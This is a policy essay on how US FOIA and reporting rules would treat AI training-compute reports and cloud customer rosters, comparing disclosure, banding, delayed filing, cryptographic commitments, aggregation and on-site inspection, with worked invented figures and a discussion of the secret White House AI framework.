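FOIA covers "agency records", and a file does not become one just because an agency has the right to see it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). It concerned a long study of diabetes treatments, run by a private group of doctors and scientists and funded entirely by about $15 million in federal grants. The study produced more than 55 million records on over 1,000 patients and suggested that a common drug raised the risk of death from heart disease.

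Other doctors doubted the result and asked for the raw data. The federal institute that funded the study had a right to inspect the data and to take permanent custody of it, but had never done either. The government had relied on the study's published findings when it proposed warning labels. The doctors argued that these links made the data agency records.

The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Justice Rehnquist wrote that FOIA covers records an agency has obtained, not those it could have obtained. Ordering the agency to use its right of access would amount to making it create a record, which FOIA does not require. He added that the government has a legal right to see enormous numbers of private documents, including those of taxpayers, securities firms and employers. If that right were enough, all of them would be open to FOIA requests.

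The same reasoning would keep a cloud provider's customer roster outside FOIA, even if a federal rule required the provider to create it. Under the January proposal, Commerce could have inspected a provider's written procedures and requested an audit. If auditors copied 500 customer records and took them back to Washington, only those 500 would become agency records. In the diabetes study, the Food and Drug Administration similarly copied a small sample of the data during an audit, and the appeals court found that the critics had received the data the agency reviewed.

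Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, would have considered how closely an agency was connected to a record and how important the record was to understanding the agency's decisions. One factor he listed was whether the agency had prompted the record's creation. That factor would favour a requester seeking a roster that existed only because Commerce demanded it, but Brennan was in dissent.

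The presumption is reversed once an agency has a copy. Under Department of Justice guidance, a record in an agency's possession is presumed to be an agency record, even if a private organisation also has a copy. A training report and the annual certification, with its customer totals and list of resellers, would therefore both fall under FOIA when they reached Commerce.

A roster held by a private company can still be subject to FOIA. In 2007 Congress extended FOIA to records that a government contractor keeps for an agency as part of managing the agency's records. If Commerce hired a company to run a central database of cloud customers, a requester could argue that FOIA covered the database. That argument would not apply to a roster that a provider keeps for its own business.

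### A provider with 200,000 accounts

Suppose a cloud provider has 200,000 business accounts and holds personal details of two people for each. Four belong to developers whose training runs cross a threshold of 10^26 operations. One thief steals the four training reports, and another steals the customer roster. For simplicity, both files cover American and foreign customers. All the figures are invented.

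The thief with the reports learns that one developer will use 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia H100 chips between 1 March and 28 April. The report does not give the number of chips, but the thief can estimate it from the compute, the dates and the H100's 16-bit speed. At a typical utilisation of 30–50%, the estimate is 81,000 to 135,000 chips. The thief also learns how the developer protects its weights and whether anyone has recently stolen them.

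A thief who steals the customer roster gets 400,000 people's details but can't tell from them who is training a large model. An account picked at random would have a 1 in 50,000 chance of being one of the four doing so. The thief would recognise any famous AI company on the roster, but would learn only that it was a customer.

The roster becomes much more revealing if the provider stores it with billing records. At $2 per chip-hour, running 100,000 chips for 58 days costs about $278 million. If ordinary accounts spend an average of $20,000 a year, a thief could sort the file by spending and find the four developers near the top. Some other large accounts might be running finished models, but the type of chip and sudden jumps in use would help tell them apart. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping identity records and usage records in separate systems.

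| | Four training reports | Roster of 200,000 accounts, without billing records |
|---|---|---|
| People identified | About 8 | About 400,000 |
| Detail in each record | Identity, size and dates of the run, chips, security | Identity, contact and payment details, times of access |
| Freshness | Describes plans when the provider files, so it dates quickly | Current while an account is open, then kept for two years |
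| Who loses most | The four developers | The provider and its ordinary customers |
| Who gains most | Rival developers and foreign governments | Rival cloud companies, fraudsters and governments looking for critics |
| Can a reader identify the company if someone removes its name? | Often, because few companies train models this large | Less often for a small business, unless its email or internet address remains |

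Because the roster is kept current, someone who stole it twice, a month apart, could also compare the copies and see which customers had joined. Two batches of training reports would show new runs but nothing about customers below the threshold.

### Rival developers, rival clouds and ordinary customers

Theft of the reports would clearly expose developers to more harm from rivals than theft of the customer roster. If losing each new report cost $20 million, the hypothetical figure used earlier, theft of all four would cost the developers $80 million. Theft of the roster alone would cost them little, though it might cost more for a start-up that had told nobody it was renting computing power.

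The comparison is closer for harm from rival cloud companies. A competitor that used the roster to win 1% of the ordinary accounts would gain 2,000 customers worth $40 million a year. Winning one of the four developers' next runs could be worth about seven times as much, and the end date in a training report would show when to make an offer. But a competitor's sales staff already know who the largest AI developers are and can approach them without a stolen report. Thousands of small customers would be much harder to find. A leaked roster would therefore probably hurt the provider more, unless one of the reports identified a large customer that its competitors had missed.

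A legitimate cloud company would also take a legal risk by using a stolen list. An employee who takes the list to a competitor may be a more realistic danger than a hacker. The provider can sue, but it may have to show that the list meets the legal test for a trade secret.

The roster is far worse for ordinary customers' privacy because it exposes about 50,000 times as many people as the reports. Money is a poor measure of this harm. If one person in 1,000 lost $1,000 to fraud, the total would be only $400,000, a small fraction of the developers' loss. Some harms are also much harder to undo than the theft of a card number, which a bank can replace within days. A dissident could go to prison if their government learned which servers host a banned website.

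A fair comparison also has to exclude risks that already existed without the law. Under the January proposal, a training report would have been a new document sent to a new recipient. The roster would mostly have expanded records that providers already had, so the law would have added to the risk of a stolen customer list only through the extra details and longer storage.

### Would event-only reporting remove the roster?

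Even if a rule required only event reports, providers would still keep a customer roster, because they have to know whom they bill. When Commerce asked in 2021 what providers collect before opening an account, commenters said practices vary but providers normally require an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice. A thief who broke into the provider in the example could still steal 200,000 customers' contact details, which is most of what a rival cloud company would want.

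The main benefit would be to privacy. Providers would have no legal reason to collect passports, record the owners of every foreign business or store two years of access times after an account closed. They might still keep some of this information to prevent fraud, but could delete it when they no longer needed it.

The reporting duty would have to apply to customers of every nationality to bring the full benefit. If it covered only foreign customers, as the January proposal did, a provider would still need to find out which customers were foreign. If it covered everyone, the provider could wait to check a customer's identity until the account's usage approached the threshold. Suppose a provider set a warning at 10^25 operations and 40 of its 200,000 accounts passed it. The provider would then have to verify only those 40 customers.

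A customer could try to avoid the warning by splitting a run among several accounts. Twenty accounts using 6 × 10^24 operations each would stay below the warning threshold but reach 1.2 × 10^26 together. Ownership records for every customer might show that one company controlled all twenty. But the chips in a large training run must constantly exchange data over fast connections, so the provider could instead look for accounts whose machines were working together and verify only those.

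BSA proposed going further by having foreign customers report their own computing use directly to the government. The provider would only check that a customer had filed the required notice. This would avoid the conflict with the Stored Communications Act and keep training details away from a provider that might also be a competitor. But the provider would need some record of its checks, and in the example that record would name the four customers training the largest models. A rival developer would find that short list much more worth stealing than the full roster.

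## How can reports reveal less and still serve regulators and the public?

A regulator that mainly wants early warning of large training runs could collect much less than BIS planned to in 2024. Each developer could report only whether it has a large run and its rough size, which would show the regulator which developers to watch. Inspectors could read the exact figures on the developer's premises. The public has a good claim to see the rules that developers must follow and rough figures for models already on sale, but a weaker claim to details of a run still in progress.

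Every way of trimming a report leaves some information exposed. The examples below use the run described earlier, in which 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips perform 2 × 10^26 operations between 1 March and 28 April at 40% utilisation.

### A yes-or-no notice

In the shortest useful report, a developer tells the agency only whether it is carrying out, or plans to start within six months, a run above 10^26 operations. A thief could not use the answer to calculate utilisation, cost or the amount of training text. But the agency could not tell a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations from one ten times as large, and it would not know which data centre to ask about. It would have to question every developer that answered yes, and the replies would recreate the detailed file that the short report was meant to avoid.

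If companies file only when they cross the threshold, the notice also reveals when they crossed it. A rival that learned the developer in the example had filed on 30 March would know that the developer's run had just passed 10^26 operations. If a supplier had also revealed that training began on 1 March, the rival could work out the run's pace.

If every developer covered by the rule files the same form on the same day each quarter, whether or not it has training to report, an outsider who sees the forms arrive can't tell from them which developers are training. The rule would have to select developers by something other than training, such as revenue or the number of chips they own, because otherwise being covered would itself reveal the training. The BIS draft partly adopted this approach by requiring a company that had filed once to confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing new to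 report.

A little-known start-up would still be badly exposed if its answer leaked, because the "yes" is its main secret.

### Bands for compute and dates

Banding means reporting a range instead of an exact figure or date. Suppose a rival already knows that the developer has 100,000 H100s working in 16-bit format. How closely it can calculate their utilisation depends on how precise the report is:

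| What the report gives | Utilisation the rival can calculate |
|---|---|
| Exact compute and dates | 40% |
| Compute between 1 and 3 × 10^26, exact dates | 20–60% |
| Exact compute, "March to April" | At least 38% |
| Exact compute, "first quarter to second quarter" | At least 13% |
| Compute between 1 and 3 × 10^26, "first quarter to second quarter" | At least 6% |

The third row shows how banding can fail. Naming only the months gives away the run's approximate length, because it filled nearly all of March and April. The run cannot have lasted more than 61 days, so the chips must have achieved at least 38% utilization. Large runs rarely exceed 50%, so the rival has a good estimate. Naming only the quarters works much better because the run fills just a third of the two quarters it spans.

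Reporting compute as a band gives limited protection if the band is narrower than the range of public estimates. Epoch AI's best public estimates have a range of a factor of three in either direction, or nine from end to end. A band from 1 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 covers a factor of three, so a rival that stole the report would still learn more than it could from the best outside estimate. A band from 10^26 to 10^27 covers a factor of ten and would remove most of that advantage.

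Updates can undo the protection that bands provide. If a developer had to notify the agency as soon as a run entered a higher band, a run at the pace in the example would trigger one notice at 10^26 operations and another at 3 × 10^26, about 58 days later. Those two dates would reveal the run's pace almost exactly. Developers should therefore update their bands only on the fixed quarterly dates. The top band also needs care, because a category such as "above 10^28" might contain only one company.

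The agency loses little information if the bands begin where legal duties begin. If a new duty applied at 5 × 10^26 operations, officials could not tell from a band of 3 to 10 × 10^26 whom it covered.

### Filing later

Developers could file reports later, since a report cannot leak before it exists. If they filed six months after a run ended, the developer in the example would report on 28 October, after releasing its model in September, so nobody could learn the launch date from the government beforehand. Under the invented figures used earlier, a report is initially worth $20 million to its owner and loses half its value every six months, so one filed after a year's delay would be worth $5 million when it arrived.

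With delayed reports, the agency would hear about the model after the public did and lose the early warning that is the main reason to have threshold-crossing reports. Delay also does less to protect utilisation figures, which go out of date slowly.

The delay is better counted from the day a run crosses the threshold, because computing logs record that date. If the delay started at a model's release, a developer that kept the model for internal use would never have to report it. If it started at the end of training, the developer could argue that fine-tuning was still going on. An agency could combine the two approaches by asking for a yes-or-no answer before the run and the banded figures a fixed number of months after the crossing.

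### Short retention and split files

The earlier estimate of leak losses showed that deleting reports makes a large difference only if the agency does it within months or if the reports contain secrets that stay valuable, such as security details. Deletion also removes the history the agency would need to see trends or prove that a company lied in an earlier filing. The agency could keep the yes-or-no answer and the band, which are enough for most trends, and delete everything else.

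Federal records law allows US agencies to delete records only on schedules approved by the National Archives, and requires them to keep any record that someone has already requested. A rival could therefore stop an agency from deleting the original reports by requesting all new ones every quarter, even if it received only redacted pages. A law that set a short retention period would also need to deal with pending requests.

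Another option is to store names and figures in separate systems and link them only by a random number. If each system has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that both are breached is 0.04%. But the chance that at least one is breached is almost 4%, about twice the risk with a single file. The split is worthwhile only if either part alone is much less useful to an outsider than both together.

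Storing the names and figures in separate files offers some protection against a curious employee, provided that no one person can open both. But the names alone would still show who had crossed the threshold, and the figures alone might identify their owner, since few companies have 100,000 chips in one place. The files are also hard to keep independent when one login opens both systems. Separate government mailboxes would not have stopped the thieves who forged Microsoft login tokens in 2023.

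### Sealed figures

A developer can also give the agency a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a figure now without letting the agency read it. The developer reveals the figure only if someone with authority asks.

Commitments commonly use a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and even a tiny change to the text gives a very different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string or recover a hard-to-guess text from its string.

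If the developer sends the agency only a hash of a start date and a compute band, a rival that stole the hash could still work out both. There are 365 possible start dates in a year, so if there are ten bands, only 3,650 combinations exist. The rival could hash them all on a laptop in a few thousandths of a second and see which one matched.

The remedy is to add a long random number before hashing:

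commitment = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

Here *H* is the hash function, *m* is the developer's statement, *r* is a secret random number and ‖ means joining *m* and *r* end to end. If *r* is 256 bits long, it has about 10^77 possible values. The rival can still list all 3,650 statements, but it would have to test each one with every possible *r*, which would take far longer than the age of the universe.

To open the commitment, the developer gives the agency *r* and *m*. The agency hashes them and checks that the result matches the string it received months earlier. If the developer had changed the date or the band since then, the strings would not match.

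The practical details can still go wrong:

- The developer needs a new random number for every filing. If it reused one, a rival that learned the number from an opened filing could break the sealed ones by trying all 3,650 statements.
- Everyone must write the statement in the same format, because "2 × 10^26" and "2e26" have different hashes.
- The agency must accept only one commitment for each run and period. Otherwise a developer could file several different claims and later open whichever suited it.
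- A developer that loses its random number cannot open its commitment, so the law would have to treat the loss as a failure to report.

A developer could seal each field separately, with its own random number, and later open the date without revealing the compute. The agency could publish the sealed strings. A FOIA requester would learn nothing from them, and publication would prove that neither side had altered a filing afterwards. But if the agency kept a copy of an opened statement, that copy would be an ordinary agency record under FOIA.

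A cryptographic commitment prevents a developer from changing a claim later, but it does not prove the claim true. A developer that used 2 × 10^26 operations could seal a statement that it had used 9 × 10^25, and the commitment would still verify. A zero-knowledge range proof can show that a sealed number lies within a certain range without revealing the number, but it too applies only to the number the developer chose to seal. To check whether that number is true, someone has to compare it with evidence the developer did not write, such as a cloud provider's billing records.

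Sealing a report also removes the early warning, because an agency can't react to a run it can't read about. Commitments are better suited to settling later disputes, such as whether a developer understated a run that produced a dangerous model. They would work best alongside a readable yes-or-no notice.

### Totals and missing names

An agency could read full reports itself and publish only totals, but when only two developers file, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. If the agency announced that all reported runs added up to 6 × 10^26 operations, the developer that had used 2 × 10^26 would know that its rival had used 4 × 10^26.

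For this reason, statistical offices often refuse to publish a total with fewer than three contributors. Even with three, two companies that shared their figures could work out the third's, and if one company's run is far larger than the others, the total is nearly its own figure. Comparing successive totals can also expose a company's figure. Suppose five developers report 2 × 10^27 operations in one quarter, and the same five plus a newcomer report 2.2 × 10^27 in the next. A rival that thought the original five's combined figure had not changed would estimate the newcomer's at 2 × 10^26.

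Adding random noise to a published total can protect individuals in a census, where one person barely affects the total, but it works poorly when one training run makes up most of the total. Noise large enough to hide a run of 4 × 10^26 operations would be almost as large as the total of 6 × 10^26, so the public would learn very little from the published number.

Removing names also may not hide who filed a report, because there are so few companies. Four yes-or-no facts that each halve the field are enough to pick out one company from 15, and the type of chip, the region, the month and whether the developer owns the machines could easily supply them. Publishing a count of runs is safer than publishing a total or a set of anonymous reports, though each filer can still learn from it how many others there are.

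### Inspection on the developer's premises

Inspectors can examine records where they are kept, so developers don't have to send them to the government. Illinois will let developers insist on this for its audits from 2028, and two companies began larger voluntary arrangements in late 2026.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees' and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

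Having an outside group read the figures in the developer's office gives the developer a clear legal advantage. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in the diabetes-study case, those figures don't become agency records merely because an agency could have asked for them. Thieves also can't steal them from the agency, because it has no copy. But the inspectors' notes and laptops become new targets. METR also now works inside two fierce competitors, and although its staff can sign confidentiality agreements, they will still remember what they saw at one company when they work at the other.

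The public may also learn less from an inspection than the evaluator's level of access suggests, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October study showed. Neither announcement makes the evaluators a substitute for a regulator. A private evaluator's agreement with a developer does not necessarily require the evaluator to tell the government that a run has crossed a threshold.

More inspectors may follow, because the six companies in the White House's September accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies choose and presumably pay their auditors, which gives the auditors some reason to be lenient.

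Inspection could fix the main weakness of a sealed filing. An inspector could open the commitment in the developer's office, compare the statement with computing logs and bills, and tell the agency only whether they matched, so the agency would not hold the figures. The agency would have to trust the inspector, and it could not easily compare developers unless all inspectors counted operations the same way.

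### The unpublished White House framework

Rivals might learn something from public disclosure, but the public also has interests of its own. The dispute over the White House's framework for reviewing AI models shows the harm secrecy can do.

On 7 August 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of its participants. It wanted a quick answer because the records' value was "measured in weeks", according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). It sued on 1 September, and a first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in the batch apart from the names of two officials.

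The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides then agreed on a narrower request in September. On 30 October the government still refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. By then, 12 weeks after the original request, much of the value Protect Democracy had described was gone.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the government's reasons. Officials withheld the seven-page framework itself by citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber security information, and the exemption for privileged internal documents. They used Exemption 4, which covers business secrets, only for 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could try a model early, because the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's cyber office. Bot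 Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

Even this refusal revealed some details, because an agency in a FOIA lawsuit normally has to list what it is withholding. Outsiders learned from the list the framework's title, date and length, and that the messages ran from 25 June to 17 September. A similar list of threshold-crossing reports could give a rival the number of filings and the date of each, which would defeat careful banding inside the reports. Regular quarterly filing would again help, because the dates would all be the same.

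Support for releasing the framework was unusually broad. Twenty-eight groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They argued that a government with first access to powerful models, and some power to restrict everyone else's access, should have to explain how it uses that position. They also said Congress needed to see the framework while it was writing AI laws. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the public should not have to trust the administration to choose fairly which AI companies could release their products, because it had retaliated against AI companies before.

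Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that a rulebook can restrain AI companies only if people outside them know the rules, according to Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. If nobody outside a company knows which models its promise covers, a journalist who learns that it released a model without a government review can't tell whether it broke that promise. The secrecy also leaves American allies guessing, Axios reported.

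*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials showed the framework to a select group and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) calls this an advantage for incumbents. Open-source developers may have lost less than the coalition feared, because the framework excludes open models, according to *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026). The article says the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. A small company with a closed model is in a worse position, because it has to guess whether the framework covers it, while larger competitors have discussed the question with officials.

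Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold. The June order therefore classified the benchmarking process and the threshold but contained no such provision for the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The coalition accepted that the government might have to withhold some passages. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy, with a classified annex if necessary. The same model makes sense for reporting rules. The government would publish who must file, what they must file and when, and keep the filings separate.

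None of these arguments requires releasing a company's training dates. The coalition wanted the government's standards and procedures, and a regulator could publish all of its reporting rules without revealing any developer's plans or training runs.

### Compute figures in public

The case for publishing company figures is more about research than accountability. Outsiders can learn a lot from a few published figures, as the disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 showed. Without such figures, lawmakers are partly guessing when they choose compute thresholds.

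The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, would make some of this information public. Representatives Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs introduced it in March 2026. Under the House text, the FTC would have a year to write disclosure rules. The rules would have to cover the computing power used to train and operate a model, the broad size and composition of its training data, its knowledge cutoff date and its scores on standard tests.

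The bill would apply to anyone offering a model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, has more than ten million monthly users or downloads, or has abilities that pose serious risks. Fully open-source models would be exempt. Disclosure would begin before commercial deployment rather than before training, so rivals would not learn of a run months in advance.

The FTC would sort the information into what a developer posts on its own website, what appears on a central FTC page, and what only the agency sees. The last group includes "sensitive" data and anything that would weaken a model's cyber security. Since the bill requires "information on" computing power rather than an exact total, the FTC could ask for ranges. If a developer published a total of 2 × 10^26 operations and 30 trillion training tokens, a rival could use the rule of six to estimate that the model has about 1.1 trillion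 active parameters. The rival would learn almost nothing new about the model's design from a range of 1 to 10 × 10^26 operations and "tens of trillions" of tokens.

Developers have good reason to worry about how the FTC would use that freedom. They could redact information to protect security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law, but would have to briefly justify each redaction. Unlike the July FRONTIER Act and the state laws, the bill doesn't expressly allow redactions to protect trade secrets. A developer might argue that its compute total is "sensitive" and belongs in the part only the FTC sees, but the agency would decide.

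NetChoice, a technology trade group, raised a trade-secret objection to a different bill, the Great American AI Act. Under this draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, licensed outside organisations would audit the largest developers. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), NetChoice's Patrick Hedger says that the bill's audits and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". The word "entrepreneurs" fits poorly, since the mandates cover developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Brendan Steinhauser of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action thought it riskier to go without the outside auditors.

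Hedger's concern is still reasonable, and it applies more strongly to publication than to audits. An auditor can read a figure without passing it to competitors, who could all see it if it were published.

Without a law like H.R. 8094, the public is unlikely to get such figures through FOIA. Justice Breyer warned of this kind of result in Argus Leader, and *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* raises a similar concern about records that matter to public safety. Justice Gorsuch replied that secrecy encourages companies to cooperate, but that argument is weaker when the law compels them to report.

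Congress can decide in advance that particular facts will be public, by having the reporting form warn developers that the agency will publish a model's compute band. Developers could still expect everything else they report to stay secret.

### Publishing later, or in rough form

Delaying publication would limit the commercial harm, because most of a report's commercial value fades within a year or two, but some of its public value fades just as quickly. Protect Democracy wanted the framework within weeks because Congress faced a decision on related legislation as early as 30 September, and a copy released a year later would have come too late to inform it. Researchers studying how compute relates to capability can wait, because a year-old figure is still good evidence about whether a threshold is in the right place. By then, better algorithms may have made the figure a poor guide to how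 much compute a rival needs.

Publishing only totals would protect companies less than delaying publication would, and it would also tell researchers less. There are so few developers that a total precise enough to study is often precise enough to expose one of them. Totals also would not show which models had used unexpectedly little compute, the information that made Anthropic's disclosure important.

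A better compromise is probably to publish the reporting rules immediately and a wide compute band for each model when it goes on sale. By then the launch date is no longer secret, and a band from 10^26 to 10^27 would not reveal utilisation. The EU's list of models with systemic risk will do something similar with a single cut-off. The exact compute total could be published a year or more later if researchers still needed it. Security details should stay private while the site is in use.

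Disclosure would harm some developers more than others. A company with unusually good algorithms would reveal its advantage if a leading model appeared in a surprisingly low band, so delayed disclosure would help it more than banding. Start-ups also have more to lose from a first disclosure. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would exempt start-ups and very small companies by revenue or research spending, whereas H.R. 8094 offers small and new businesses only guidance and three months without penalties.

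A rule that applies at launch would miss models that a developer never sells. An agency that received yes-or-no notices could publish, after a year's delay, how many training runs above the threshold had not led to a public model. If that number were large, Congress would know that the most capable systems were staying inside the companies that built them, and no company would have had to give its name or a date.
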